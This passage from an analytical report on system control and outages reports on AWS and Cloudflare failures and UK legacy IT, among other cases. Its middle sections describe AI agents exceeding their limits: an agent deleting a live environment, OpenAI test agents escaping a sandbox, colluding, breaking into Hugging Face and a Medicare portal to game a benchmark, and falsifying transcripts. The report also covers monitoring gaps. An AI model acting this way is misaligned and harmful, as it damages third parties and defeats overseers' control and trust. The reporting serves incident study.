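Woods counts further outages at Microsoft's cloud service Azure and at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, within about a month of the AWS failure, and sees new risks in them. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) reports that the AWS fault spread to 113 dependent AWS services and caused damage that estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet it also finds that each failure stayed within the group of services that depended on that one supplier. A run of outages can also be chance. Surfing Complexity makes this point about two Cloudflare failures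 close together, with a calculation. If 12 accidents fall at random over a year of 12 equal months, the probability that every month gets exactly one is

$$\frac{12!}{12^{12}} \approx 0.00005$$

or about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are almost certain. The evidence that one supplier's failure can hit many firms is therefore strong, while a bad month says little about whether such failures are becoming more common.

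Hochstein, who applies Woods's ideas to software, doubts that firms can ever end outages. *Why this stuff is hard* (Hochstein, 2023) cites the "law of stretched systems", the idea that people soon use up any spare capacity by asking more of the system. If that is right, managers will always be tempted to use up the slack that would have helped AWS at 2:25 am.

### AI coding tools at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages. A second report in March linked AI to failures of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon disputed both reports. Neither concerns the October 2025 outage, which AI coding tools did not cause (PC Gamer, *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*).

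| Subject | What reporters' sources described | What Amazon replied |
|---|---|---|
| AWS outage, December 2025 | An AI agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, which was down for 13 hours | A brief interruption to one service in one region, caused by a person's misconfigured permissions |
| Another AWS outage | A different AI tool was involved | "Entirely false", because the event happened elsewhere in Amazon |
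| Shopping site failures, March 2026 | A briefing note connected some of a "trend of incidents" with AI-assisted changes | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval of AI-assisted changes | Senior engineers must now sign them off | No such new requirement |

The claim that AI tools were involved in outages at Amazon mostly holds up. According to the Financial Times, as reported by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have happened with any tool, and that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending. But Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that a company spokesperson called the involvement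 of AI tools a "coincidence", which concedes that they were involved.

The two versions are compatible. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro used them to delete a working system in order to change it. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but few engineers would choose that method. Nancy Leveson would probably point to the lack of a constraint preventing any person or machine from deleting such a system alone. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Jacobs reports that it also added staff training on its AI tools, which suggests that their part in the outage was not pure coincidence.

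The evidence for a second AWS outage is weaker. Amazon acknowledges an incident but says it happened outside AWS, and the reporters' sources are anonymous.

Amazon and press reports disagree about how far AI contributed to recent outages of its shopping site. Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting about the outages on 10 March (Rogelberg, 2026). The briefing note, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, listed as a contributing factor uses of generative AI whose safeguards "are not yet fully established". Amazon replied that in the one relevant incident an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. The published evidence does not show that AI-written code brought the site down. It is unclear whether Amazon introduced a new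 approval rule, because the reports rely on internal messages that the public cannot read in full.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells these tools to customers, and some of the employees who spoke to reporters were already unhappy with the push to use AI, including a reported goal that 80% of developers use it every week. By October Amazon had shifted its emphasis, and *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for engineers that stresses outcomes over which tools they use.

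An engineering report on the December outage could settle much of this, but AWS commits to publishing a summary only after a failure with "broad and significant customer impact". An interruption to one cost-tracking service in one region probably does not meet that standard.

### What firms choose to report

A post-incident report is usually reliable about the technical cause of a failure, partly because outsiders can check it and would probably expose a false account. Microsoft published its own analysis of the CrowdStrike crashes, and outside network monitors saw Facebook disappear from the internet. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what happened inside a firm in the months before a failure. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and quotes a long-serving employee who calls the workload "untenable". That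 does not prove that the cuts contributed to any outage, but a firm has little incentive to investigate publicly whether they did.

Engineers also tend to report the defect they found, which Hochstein thinks misleads even their own firms. Large systems always run with some faults, so a defect alone cannot explain why a system failed on a particular night. Hochstein dislikes the name of AWS's internal review, "Correction of Error", because it directs attention to the mistake and away from how the work normally succeeds. The objection fits the AWS outage, because fixing the race condition prevents the same empty record, but the outage was long mostly because of queues that no one had practised clearing. AWS did promise new tests of that recovery.

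The times in these reports show whether a firm regained control quickly enough in a particular failure, but not how often it does, because the firm chooses which failures to describe. Cloudflare listed just under two incidents a day for most of 2025, and AWS about one every nine days. Hochstein attributes the gap almost entirely to Cloudflare's greater openness, so ranking the firms by these figures would penalise Cloudflare for telling its customers more.

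## Investigations of AI agents that went beyond their limits

The outages at AWS, CrowdStrike and Facebook came from programs that did what people had written them to do, in circumstances those people had not expected. In 2026 AI companies began to report another kind of failure, in which AI agents working on ordinary tasks used methods nobody had planned and got into other organisations' computers. The best documented case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events, and three outside researchers published a longer study of how the agents behaved. The list is more useful for judging control because it shows what OpenAI's staff had seen at each stage.

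### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, sealed environments that should have no open route to the internet. For these tests, it also removes some of the safeguards that its public products have, to find out the most a model can do. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

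Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task (0.93 ÷ 198 against 0.07 ÷ 700). OpenAI thinks these tasks were a major reason the agents began to explore their surroundings.

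Training probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for reaching a goal through a flaw in the set-up, and that this became more common during one training run. OpenAI nonetheless blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". An attack on this scale was certainly unusual, but "rare" is hard to reconcile with behaviour that training had been strengthening.

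### Who knew what, and when

The first messages between agents appeared during training, two months before the attack. The agents left them on an internal server meant only to supply software.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a message asking others for a missing file, and more messages followed | No sign that anyone noticed |
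| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this date an internal team saw some of the messages and the disallowed access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the server | An alert on the 27th led responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents put the server out of action | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the server and told its developer about the weakness |
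| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again, by a different route | OpenAI resumed the tests on the 7th and did not notice the second escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a group of computers inside OpenAI | An alert went off, and staff began stopping the tests |
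| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its alert to the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and then told the public |

Some staff did notice, and the problem was what happened afterwards. Early press reports gave a simpler account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, wrote that staff "didn't notice for weeks".

The alert came on 27 June, a day after the agents gained administrator rights, and the responders correctly worked out that agents in the test were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms and so taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as intended. The Post Office was in a similar position when it read each new shortfall as a sign of a dishonest subpostmaster.

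After the outage a week later, staff knew that agents had taken over the server. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests within three days. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time, although responders on 27 June had already identified the message board. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone had tried to tell the leaders.

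Barkett and colleagues cite the attack in arguing that AI developers are coming to treat warnings as normal. The timing partly supports this, since staff saw warnings in May and June and the tests continued. But different people seem to have seen different warnings, each only once, so nobody had much chance to get used to them.

### How much time there was

The agents regained internet access just after midnight, universal time, on 8 July. They first extracted private data from Hugging Face's systems about 76.5 hours later, at 4:38 am on 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes to get from an alert to stopping the first runs. If an alert had sounded when the agents regained access and staff had reacted as fast, they would have had about 71 hours to spare. In July, therefore, staff could decide and stop the runs quickly enough, but nobody detected the problem in time,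 whereas in June the decision was at fault.

As with the bank in the invented example, the answer depends on what counts as serious harm. On 13 May, an agent used a stranger's Hugging Face credentials, which were already exposed online, to look for a file. On 26 May, agents used several more credentials to create material on the site. If using other people's accounts without permission is serious harm, the agents had caused it about two weeks before the first known sighting by staff.

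OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on its own computers, not directly from the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and called Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a worried customer, without knowing that its own agents were the intruders.

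OpenAI also had a monitoring method that might have caught the agents earlier. It used AI models to read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that other models write as they work. But OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its staff's coding tools and used it much less on research tests. OpenAI believes that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were often very explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, and it has not published how many harmless runs the system would also have flagged. If the system produces hundreds of false alarms a week, staff may treat a real one as their colleagues did on 27 June.

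The new rules for responding to alerts seem more important. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of what happened before the *Challenger* launch.

### Six days at OpenAI

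OpenAI also invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They reported their study in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI first offered them two days at its offices, from 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for their analysis.

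The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from its last week. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once it gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. At least one agent refused, writing in its reasoning that the activity was malicious.

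The researchers inferred the agents' motive from that written reasoning. Agents with impossible tasks were looking for a general way to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out what answers the test expected, but they did not hand these in because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automatic grader would check how they had reached an answer and fail them. They turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks on the first day. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but treated helping the other agents as a good enough reason to join.

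OpenAI's account differs slightly, describing agents that were trying to steal solutions. The difference matters in practice because a company worried about stolen answers can take them offline, but agents trying to learn how they will be graded might look almost anywhere. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because they matched messages to the agents that wrote them and read what those agents had written just beforehand. Still, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

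There was also too much evidence for three people to read, including about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The researchers relied on AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, which accounted for about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Hjalmar Wijk of METR calls it "very credulous" in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express.

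The researchers' counts are more reliable than their accounts of what happened. To check that OpenAI had supplied the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant messages that week. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. Investigators of the Horizon scandal had to deal with lost logs and forgetful witnesses, but not with software that deliberately falsified records.

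### The dispute over independence

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered "a small part of the things that went on here". Shlegeris thought the agents' takeover of computers inside OpenAI on 19 July was probably more important. That takeover and the first signs in May fell outside the agreed dates. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI had responded well.

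On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further and argued that nobody should call the work independent. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The investigators' access to the next incident also depended on OpenAI choosing to invite them back. Another commenter objected that the investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told the investigators that it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

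METR has described a more demanding kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, and this could take weeks or months.

The investigators did not claim to have met that standard. They described the limits of their work at length and opened by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal they noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. They also argued that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and that OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming. OpenAI twice extended the visit when the data proved inadequate, which supports the second point. But Ajeya Cotra of METR told the New York Times that the investigators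 learned only on the last day how the agents organised themselves, which suggests that a seventh day might have changed the findings again.

The study seems trustworthy about the agents' behaviour in the one week it covered. It does little to confirm OpenAI's timeline, because the researchers did not examine how the company handled the incident and did not see its report before publication. The evidence for what staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent an embarrassing decision like that of 27 June, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left out other alerts.

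The terms have since improved somewhat. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. If they work full time, that is roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators in the summer. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will still choose which employees Apollo can speak with, and that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

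### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its September 2026 paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reports that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The models broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

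Anthropic's mistake about its own system was more basic than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to escape from their sandbox, whereas Anthropic had left its tests connected to the outside world. Its staff believed the tests were isolated and told the models so in their instructions. TSB's staff made a similar error when they assumed that two data centres had matching configurations. A fairly simple check could have revealed either mistake beforehand.

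Companies also learned more by searching their old records. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This assurance covered only Australian sites, and the same month Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some run by US agencies. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

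### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched its own records and found an earlier break-in. On 18 June, nine days before the alert that on-call staff set aside, one of its agents was researching Australian spending on medicines as part of an internal test. After a government website refused it some of the data, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

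The delay angered the government more. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia about the break-in. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company found the evidence on 11 August and took another 30 days to send a notice, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts".

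The notice went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails that the government tabled in parliament. The notice arrived at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September. Staff first saw it in a daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began to validate it on the Monday and confirmed the weakness on the Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

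The agency was quicker than OpenAI had been, but its systems had not detected the intruder. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and Services Australia did not know that anyone had broken into its portal, which ran on a legacy system.

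In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went from suspicion to public disclosure in about a day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, whereas the Australian victim knew nothing. Two cases are too few to show that a company reports faster when it is about to be found out, and OpenAI was also working through billions of test and training runs that summer. But they show why a government might not want to let the company decide when to disclose.

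Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short". Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, testified that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access. In November the Australian government announced that AI companies would have to report at once when a model acts out of control. Infobae points out that the government did not define acting out of control, or set deadlines and penalties. Without a definition, a company could argue that an agent which broke into a website was still under control, because staff could have switched it off if they had known.

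### New causes and old mistakes

Closing the route an AI agent used is much weaker evidence of regained control than a repair after an outage, because an ordinary software fault does not adapt to its repair. After AWS switched off the programs that had emptied its address record, they did not start emptying it by another method. OpenAI's staff finished repairing their server on 6 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet by a different route. In Ashby's terms, a controller can prepare a response to each disturbance on a list, but these agents kept adding new disturbances to the list. This may be why the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

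The other new feature is that one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others. OpenAI had planned for agents that worked alone. Its staff might have judged each agent harmless enough from its own run and still have missed what the agents were doing together. Perrow would recognise this as interactive complexity, though he had in mind physical parts such as valves and pumps, whereas these agents left one another messages.

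The human response was much more familiar. At Knight Capital nobody read the 97 emails that identified the fault, and at Citigroup a team failed to pass on 284 alerts. OpenAI's responders read their alert and understood much of it, yet the result was the same. In 2011 Knight had fixed one desk's error without asking where else it could happen. OpenAI likewise repaired the weakness on its server in July without addressing the agents' reasons for attacking it. The eight weeks from the first message to the restart look like a short version of Turner's incubation period.

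Responsibility was divided too. One team saw the messages in May, other staff assessed the alert in June, and the leaders who could have connected the two did not know that the message board existed. Carlucci and colleagues had searched AI companies' public documents for a named person with the power to pause a model and found none. In its plan, OpenAI now promises to clarify who may pause or end a test after such misbehaviour, which suggests that this was unclear on 27 June.

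## Audits and counts

The investigations of OpenAI's agents, the public inquiries, the regulators' orders and the outage reports all began with a known failure. An auditor can instead start from a list of systems and check how well an organisation controls each one, whether or not it has failed. A count of incidents includes only failures, but it can cover those too small for anyone to write a report about. Such a count means little unless we know who reported the cases, what qualified as a case, and how many there could have been. Most published counts leave out at least one of these details.

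### The British government's critical systems

Until 2023 the British government relied on departments to assess their own cyber security. From their answers it estimated that 25% of its organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. In April 2023 it launched GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check departments' assessments of their own systems. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported the first year's results in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). In that year 35 departments and agencies assessed 72 systems that they considered critical to their most important services, and reviewers checked 58 of them.

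Several basic controls were weak across departments, including asset management (keeping track of equipment and software), protective monitoring (watching for signs of trouble) and response planning. The scheme is about cyber attacks, but these weaknesses affect most of the control loop. A department that does not know which machines it runs has a poor model of its own systems. Without monitoring it cannot observe them, and without a plan it will act late, whether the problem is an attack or a faulty update.

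The results also surprised the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reports that a committee of MPs noted that resilience was "substantially lower" than officials there had expected. Those officials had formed their expectations when departments were grading themselves, so they too had an inaccurate view of resilience.

Departments chose which systems to put forward, so it is hard to say how far the findings apply to others. Critical systems may get more care than the rest, in which case the others are probably worse, but critical systems may also be unusually old and complicated. A low score for a control does not measure the chance that the system will fail.

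The National Audit Office's ordinary financial audits cover more ground, checking around 400 sets of public accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Its *Spending watchdog reports financial audit insights across government*, from January 2026, lists IT controls and the handling of IT changes among the common weaknesses. The audits cover all 17 major departments, so they avoid the problem of departments choosing what to show. But the auditors mainly check whether the accounts are right, and a department can produce accurate accounts with a system it would struggle to repair.

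### Counting legacy systems

The officials who ran GovAssure excluded legacy systems, which are old systems still in use that are hard to maintain, change or secure. They did so because many of the recommended controls would not apply to these systems. As a result, the government had no detailed assessment of how vulnerable legacy systems were, or of whether departments had isolated them from the rest of their networks.

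In March 2024 departments listed at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning that serious trouble was likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded repair plans for 120 of the 228. Civil Service World reported that by January 2025 the list had grown to 319 systems in 28 organisations, with about a quarter rated red.

The other main source is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), for which officials gathered the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. It estimates that 28% of central government's systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. It counts a system as legacy if the product has reached the end of its life, the supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it, it costs too much to keep, or it carries more risk than the organisation accepts. Most private firms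 use a broader definition, which would give a higher share.

Readers can easily misquote these figures, because the same percentage turns up in three places with three meanings.

| 28% of what? | Which were | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Central government's systems in 2024 | Legacy | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| The 228 legacy systems that departments reported in March 2024 | Rated red | National Audit Office |
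| Red-rated legacy systems | Without money for repairs | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

The 26% figure is just as hard to interpret. It is the legacy share in 2023, but the review also found that the number of legacy systems had risen by 26% in a year. If both figures described the same set of systems, the total number of government systems would have had to grow by about 17% (1.26 ÷ (28 ÷ 26) ≈ 1.17). That is possible, but the figures more likely come from different exercises. The share is an average of survey answers, while the number comes from an annual assessment in which departments list what they have, and a department that searches harder will list more. The growth from 228 to 319 could therefore mean that systems were ageing, records were improving or more organisations had replied.

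An average of survey answers can also mislead if it gives every organisation equal weight. Suppose a small agency has 10 systems, 6 of them legacy, and a large department has 990, 99 of them legacy. Their legacy shares are 60% and 10%, which average 35%, but only 105 of the 1,000 systems, or 10.5%, are legacy. Organisations' answers in the review ranged from 10% to 60%, so the weighting could matter a good deal. About 15% of respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate.

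Nobody knows how many legacy assets the government has in total. Computer Weekly quotes MPs who called it "wholly unacceptable" that the department did not know the figure. It is also unclear what counts as one system. Guy's and St Thomas', a single hospital trust in London, identified 371 legacy systems, more than 28 central government organisations combined. This comparison draws on a report by the think tank Re:State, covered in City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*. The trust almost certainly does not have more ageing technology than all those organisations. It may have counted smaller things as systems, or looked harder after two of its data centres failed in a heatwave in 2022.

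Numbers like these also change meaning as people repeat them. City AM reported that the National Audit Office had warned that 58 critical systems were facing risks, but 58 was the number of systems reviewers checked.

The audits establish fairly well why legacy systems stay. Half of the survey's respondents reported that money set aside for repairing these systems frequently went to something else. The agency that licenses British drivers, for example, had to pay for changes to electric vehicle policy and so delayed its modernisation. Each postponement is reasonable by itself, much like the steps in Carlucci and colleagues' sketch of how an AI company's safety margin could shrink.

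### A record that went out of date

In 2025 the department stopped collecting the legacy figures because the work was a burden on other departments. When peers asked in April 2026 how much of the 28% had since been repaired or retired, the minister replied that no comprehensive account was available, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government's Cyber Action Plan, published three months earlier, still used the 28% estimate. In the plan, the government also conceded that public bodies would miss the 2030 target for resilience to known kinds of attack, according to Rowe's *Cyber action plan for UK*.

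Emran Mian, the department's most senior civil servant, described the limits of the data in two letters to MPs. In February 2026 he wrote that officials had not updated the list during 2025, that some systems on it might since have been fixed, and that others might have become legacy systems without being added (extracts in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). He asked the committee to keep the list confidential so that it would not guide attackers to weak systems. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the ratings.

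In May he explained why the department could not use the list to prioritise repairs. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarises the reasons, which include missing data from the health service, the police and local councils. The scores also measure how outdated a system is, not how much depends on it. A very old program that prints staff car park permits could score worse than a slightly newer one that pays pensions. Deciding what to repair first requires knowing how soon a failure would cause serious harm, which the framework was not designed to measure.

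Better data has been slow to arrive. The Government Digital Service, which runs shared government technology, planned a new way of collecting it for June 2026, then postponed it to autumn because the team responsible was not fully in place. But in July, Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* described the new approach as already published. The service's own timetable is probably more reliable, since it gives a reason for the delay. In October the government promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a taskforce on legacy systems, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It had already abolished the department that held the old list, and the committee's chair said this had added to concerns about who was responsible.

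The same thing seems to happen with other records of this kind. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), Joe Hill of Re:State says that officials occasionally map what the public sector spends on technology, find that it takes a very long time, and decide that they cannot do it every year. An audit goes out of date as the systems change. Automation might make these records easier to keep up to date. Mian's department wants to capture the data automatically, and reports that in a trial at the environment department, AI coding tools did nine months of work on old software in four weeks. The result is promising, but it comes from a single trial, and the department that ran it was also promoting the tools.

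### Outages that nobody adds up

Counts of outages have similar gaps. In the 2025 review, a quarter of survey respondents reported critical outages during 2024, and NHS England alone had 123. The review acknowledges that nobody records the number or effects of incidents centrally. The survey result may not mean that a quarter of organisations had outages, because several people at one organisation could have reported the same one. The review gives the NHS England figure without the number of systems that could have failed or the hours they were down. A count of 123 would be alarming for a hundred systems but much less so for ten thousand.

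A high incident count may go with better preparation. In October 2024 the health service in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire had a major network incident every week. One NHS technology executive told the reviewers that response plans were "so regularly tested because we’ve had so many incidents". TSB and AWS, by contrast, struggled with recoveries that nobody had practised.

A count of incidents can depend more on the rule for what is counted than on how many occur. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's technical authority on cyber attacks, handled 777 potentially severe incidents in the year to August 2021 and 430 in the year to August 2024. The total fell by 45%, but it is a poor measure of how many incidents occurred because it depends on which ones the centre takes on. Of the 430, 89 were "nationally significant", and the number in that category had risen by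 half in a year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Shared suppliers can also inflate counts of failures. Every organisation in the government's survey used one of two cloud companies, often with default settings that put their work in the same places. If a regional failure like the AWS outage of October 2025 hit 40 of them, a count by organisation would rise by 40 for a single failure.

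### Whether banks can add up their own risks

Bank supervisors have kept a more consistent count for longer. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that some large banks' computing systems could not give managers a proper view of the banks' risks. Suppose an investment fund borrows from a bank's New York office and trades with its London office under a slightly different name. If the fund gets into trouble, managers need to know that evening how much the whole bank could lose. Staff have to recognise the two names as one client, check that both offices calculate the possible loss in the same way, and make sure both figures are from that day. The total can be wrong even when each office's system works properly.

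In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for supervising banks, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data. Eleven of them apply to banks, and the largest banks had three years to comply. For the committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), national supervisors used data from June 2022 to rate 31 global banks on each principle, from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully complied with). Only two banks got a 4 on every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31 banks. According to an earlier report in the same series, three banks were fully compliant in 2017 and none were at the end of 2018.

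"Two out of 31" sounds worse than it is, because a bank drops out of the count if it misses full marks on a single principle. If every bank had an 80% chance of full marks on each principle, and the chances were independent, the expected number of fully compliant banks would be

$$31 \times 0.8^{11} \approx 2.7$$

The calculation shows that a very low count is compatible with fairly high scores, although the real chances are neither equal nor independent. Most banks did score 3 or 4, and a 3 means only minor work remains.

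*After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) reproduces figures from the accountancy firm PwC showing that banks' average rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Scores for producing data on time and for accurate reports fell, and one bank dropped to the lowest possible rating for governance. But the Basel Committee warns that supervisors in some countries had started to look harder, for example by inspecting banks on site, and that the pandemic had exposed previously unseen weaknesses. A bank's score may therefore have fallen because its supervisor knew more about it, even if its control had not changed.

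The Committee also keeps the ratings anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the two compliant banks handle a crisis better than the other 29. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much control a point on the scale represents.

There has been no new count since 2023. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter that draws on meetings with supervisors and banks, reports that some banks still find it hard to produce an accurate report at short notice, particularly in a crisis. It suggests that banks practise this in good times. The European Central Bank has been firmer. It issued a guide in May 2024, made the subject a priority for 2025 to 2027, and has threatened to escalate its measures against banks that do not improve. Timed practice reports would probably be more informative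 than more ratings, because a supervisor could compare how long a bank takes with how long it would have in a crisis.

### Facebook's data and its own engineers

The Basel newsletter names data lineage as another persistent difficulty. Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from, where it went and what it was used for. Old systems, scattered databases and constant change make this record hard to keep.

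Some Facebook users gave the company a phone number to protect their accounts. Facebook also used those numbers to suggest friends and help advertisers, until outsiders found out and it had to stop. To keep a promise to use security numbers only for security, a company must find every copy of them. Suppose the friend-suggestion team copies the numbers into its own table, and the advertising team copies that table. The last copy is a column of phone numbers, some from security settings and some from public profiles. Nobody can tell which ones the promise covers unless each number was copied with a label showing its source.

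In 2021 privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division wrote an internal document about this problem, which was leaked to Motherboard, a technology news site. The engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how Facebook's systems used data. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could put it back. They concluded that Facebook could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such commitments. European law already required companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones.

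Facebook replied that it was "simply inaccurate" to treat the document as proof that Facebook was breaking the law, because the engineers had not described the company's extensive processes and controls. Two employees it made available to Motherboard conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data. They pointed out that some labels did exist, including one that follows the data of users who have opted out of having it used for advertising. They also described planned tools that would trace data automatically and depend less on people.

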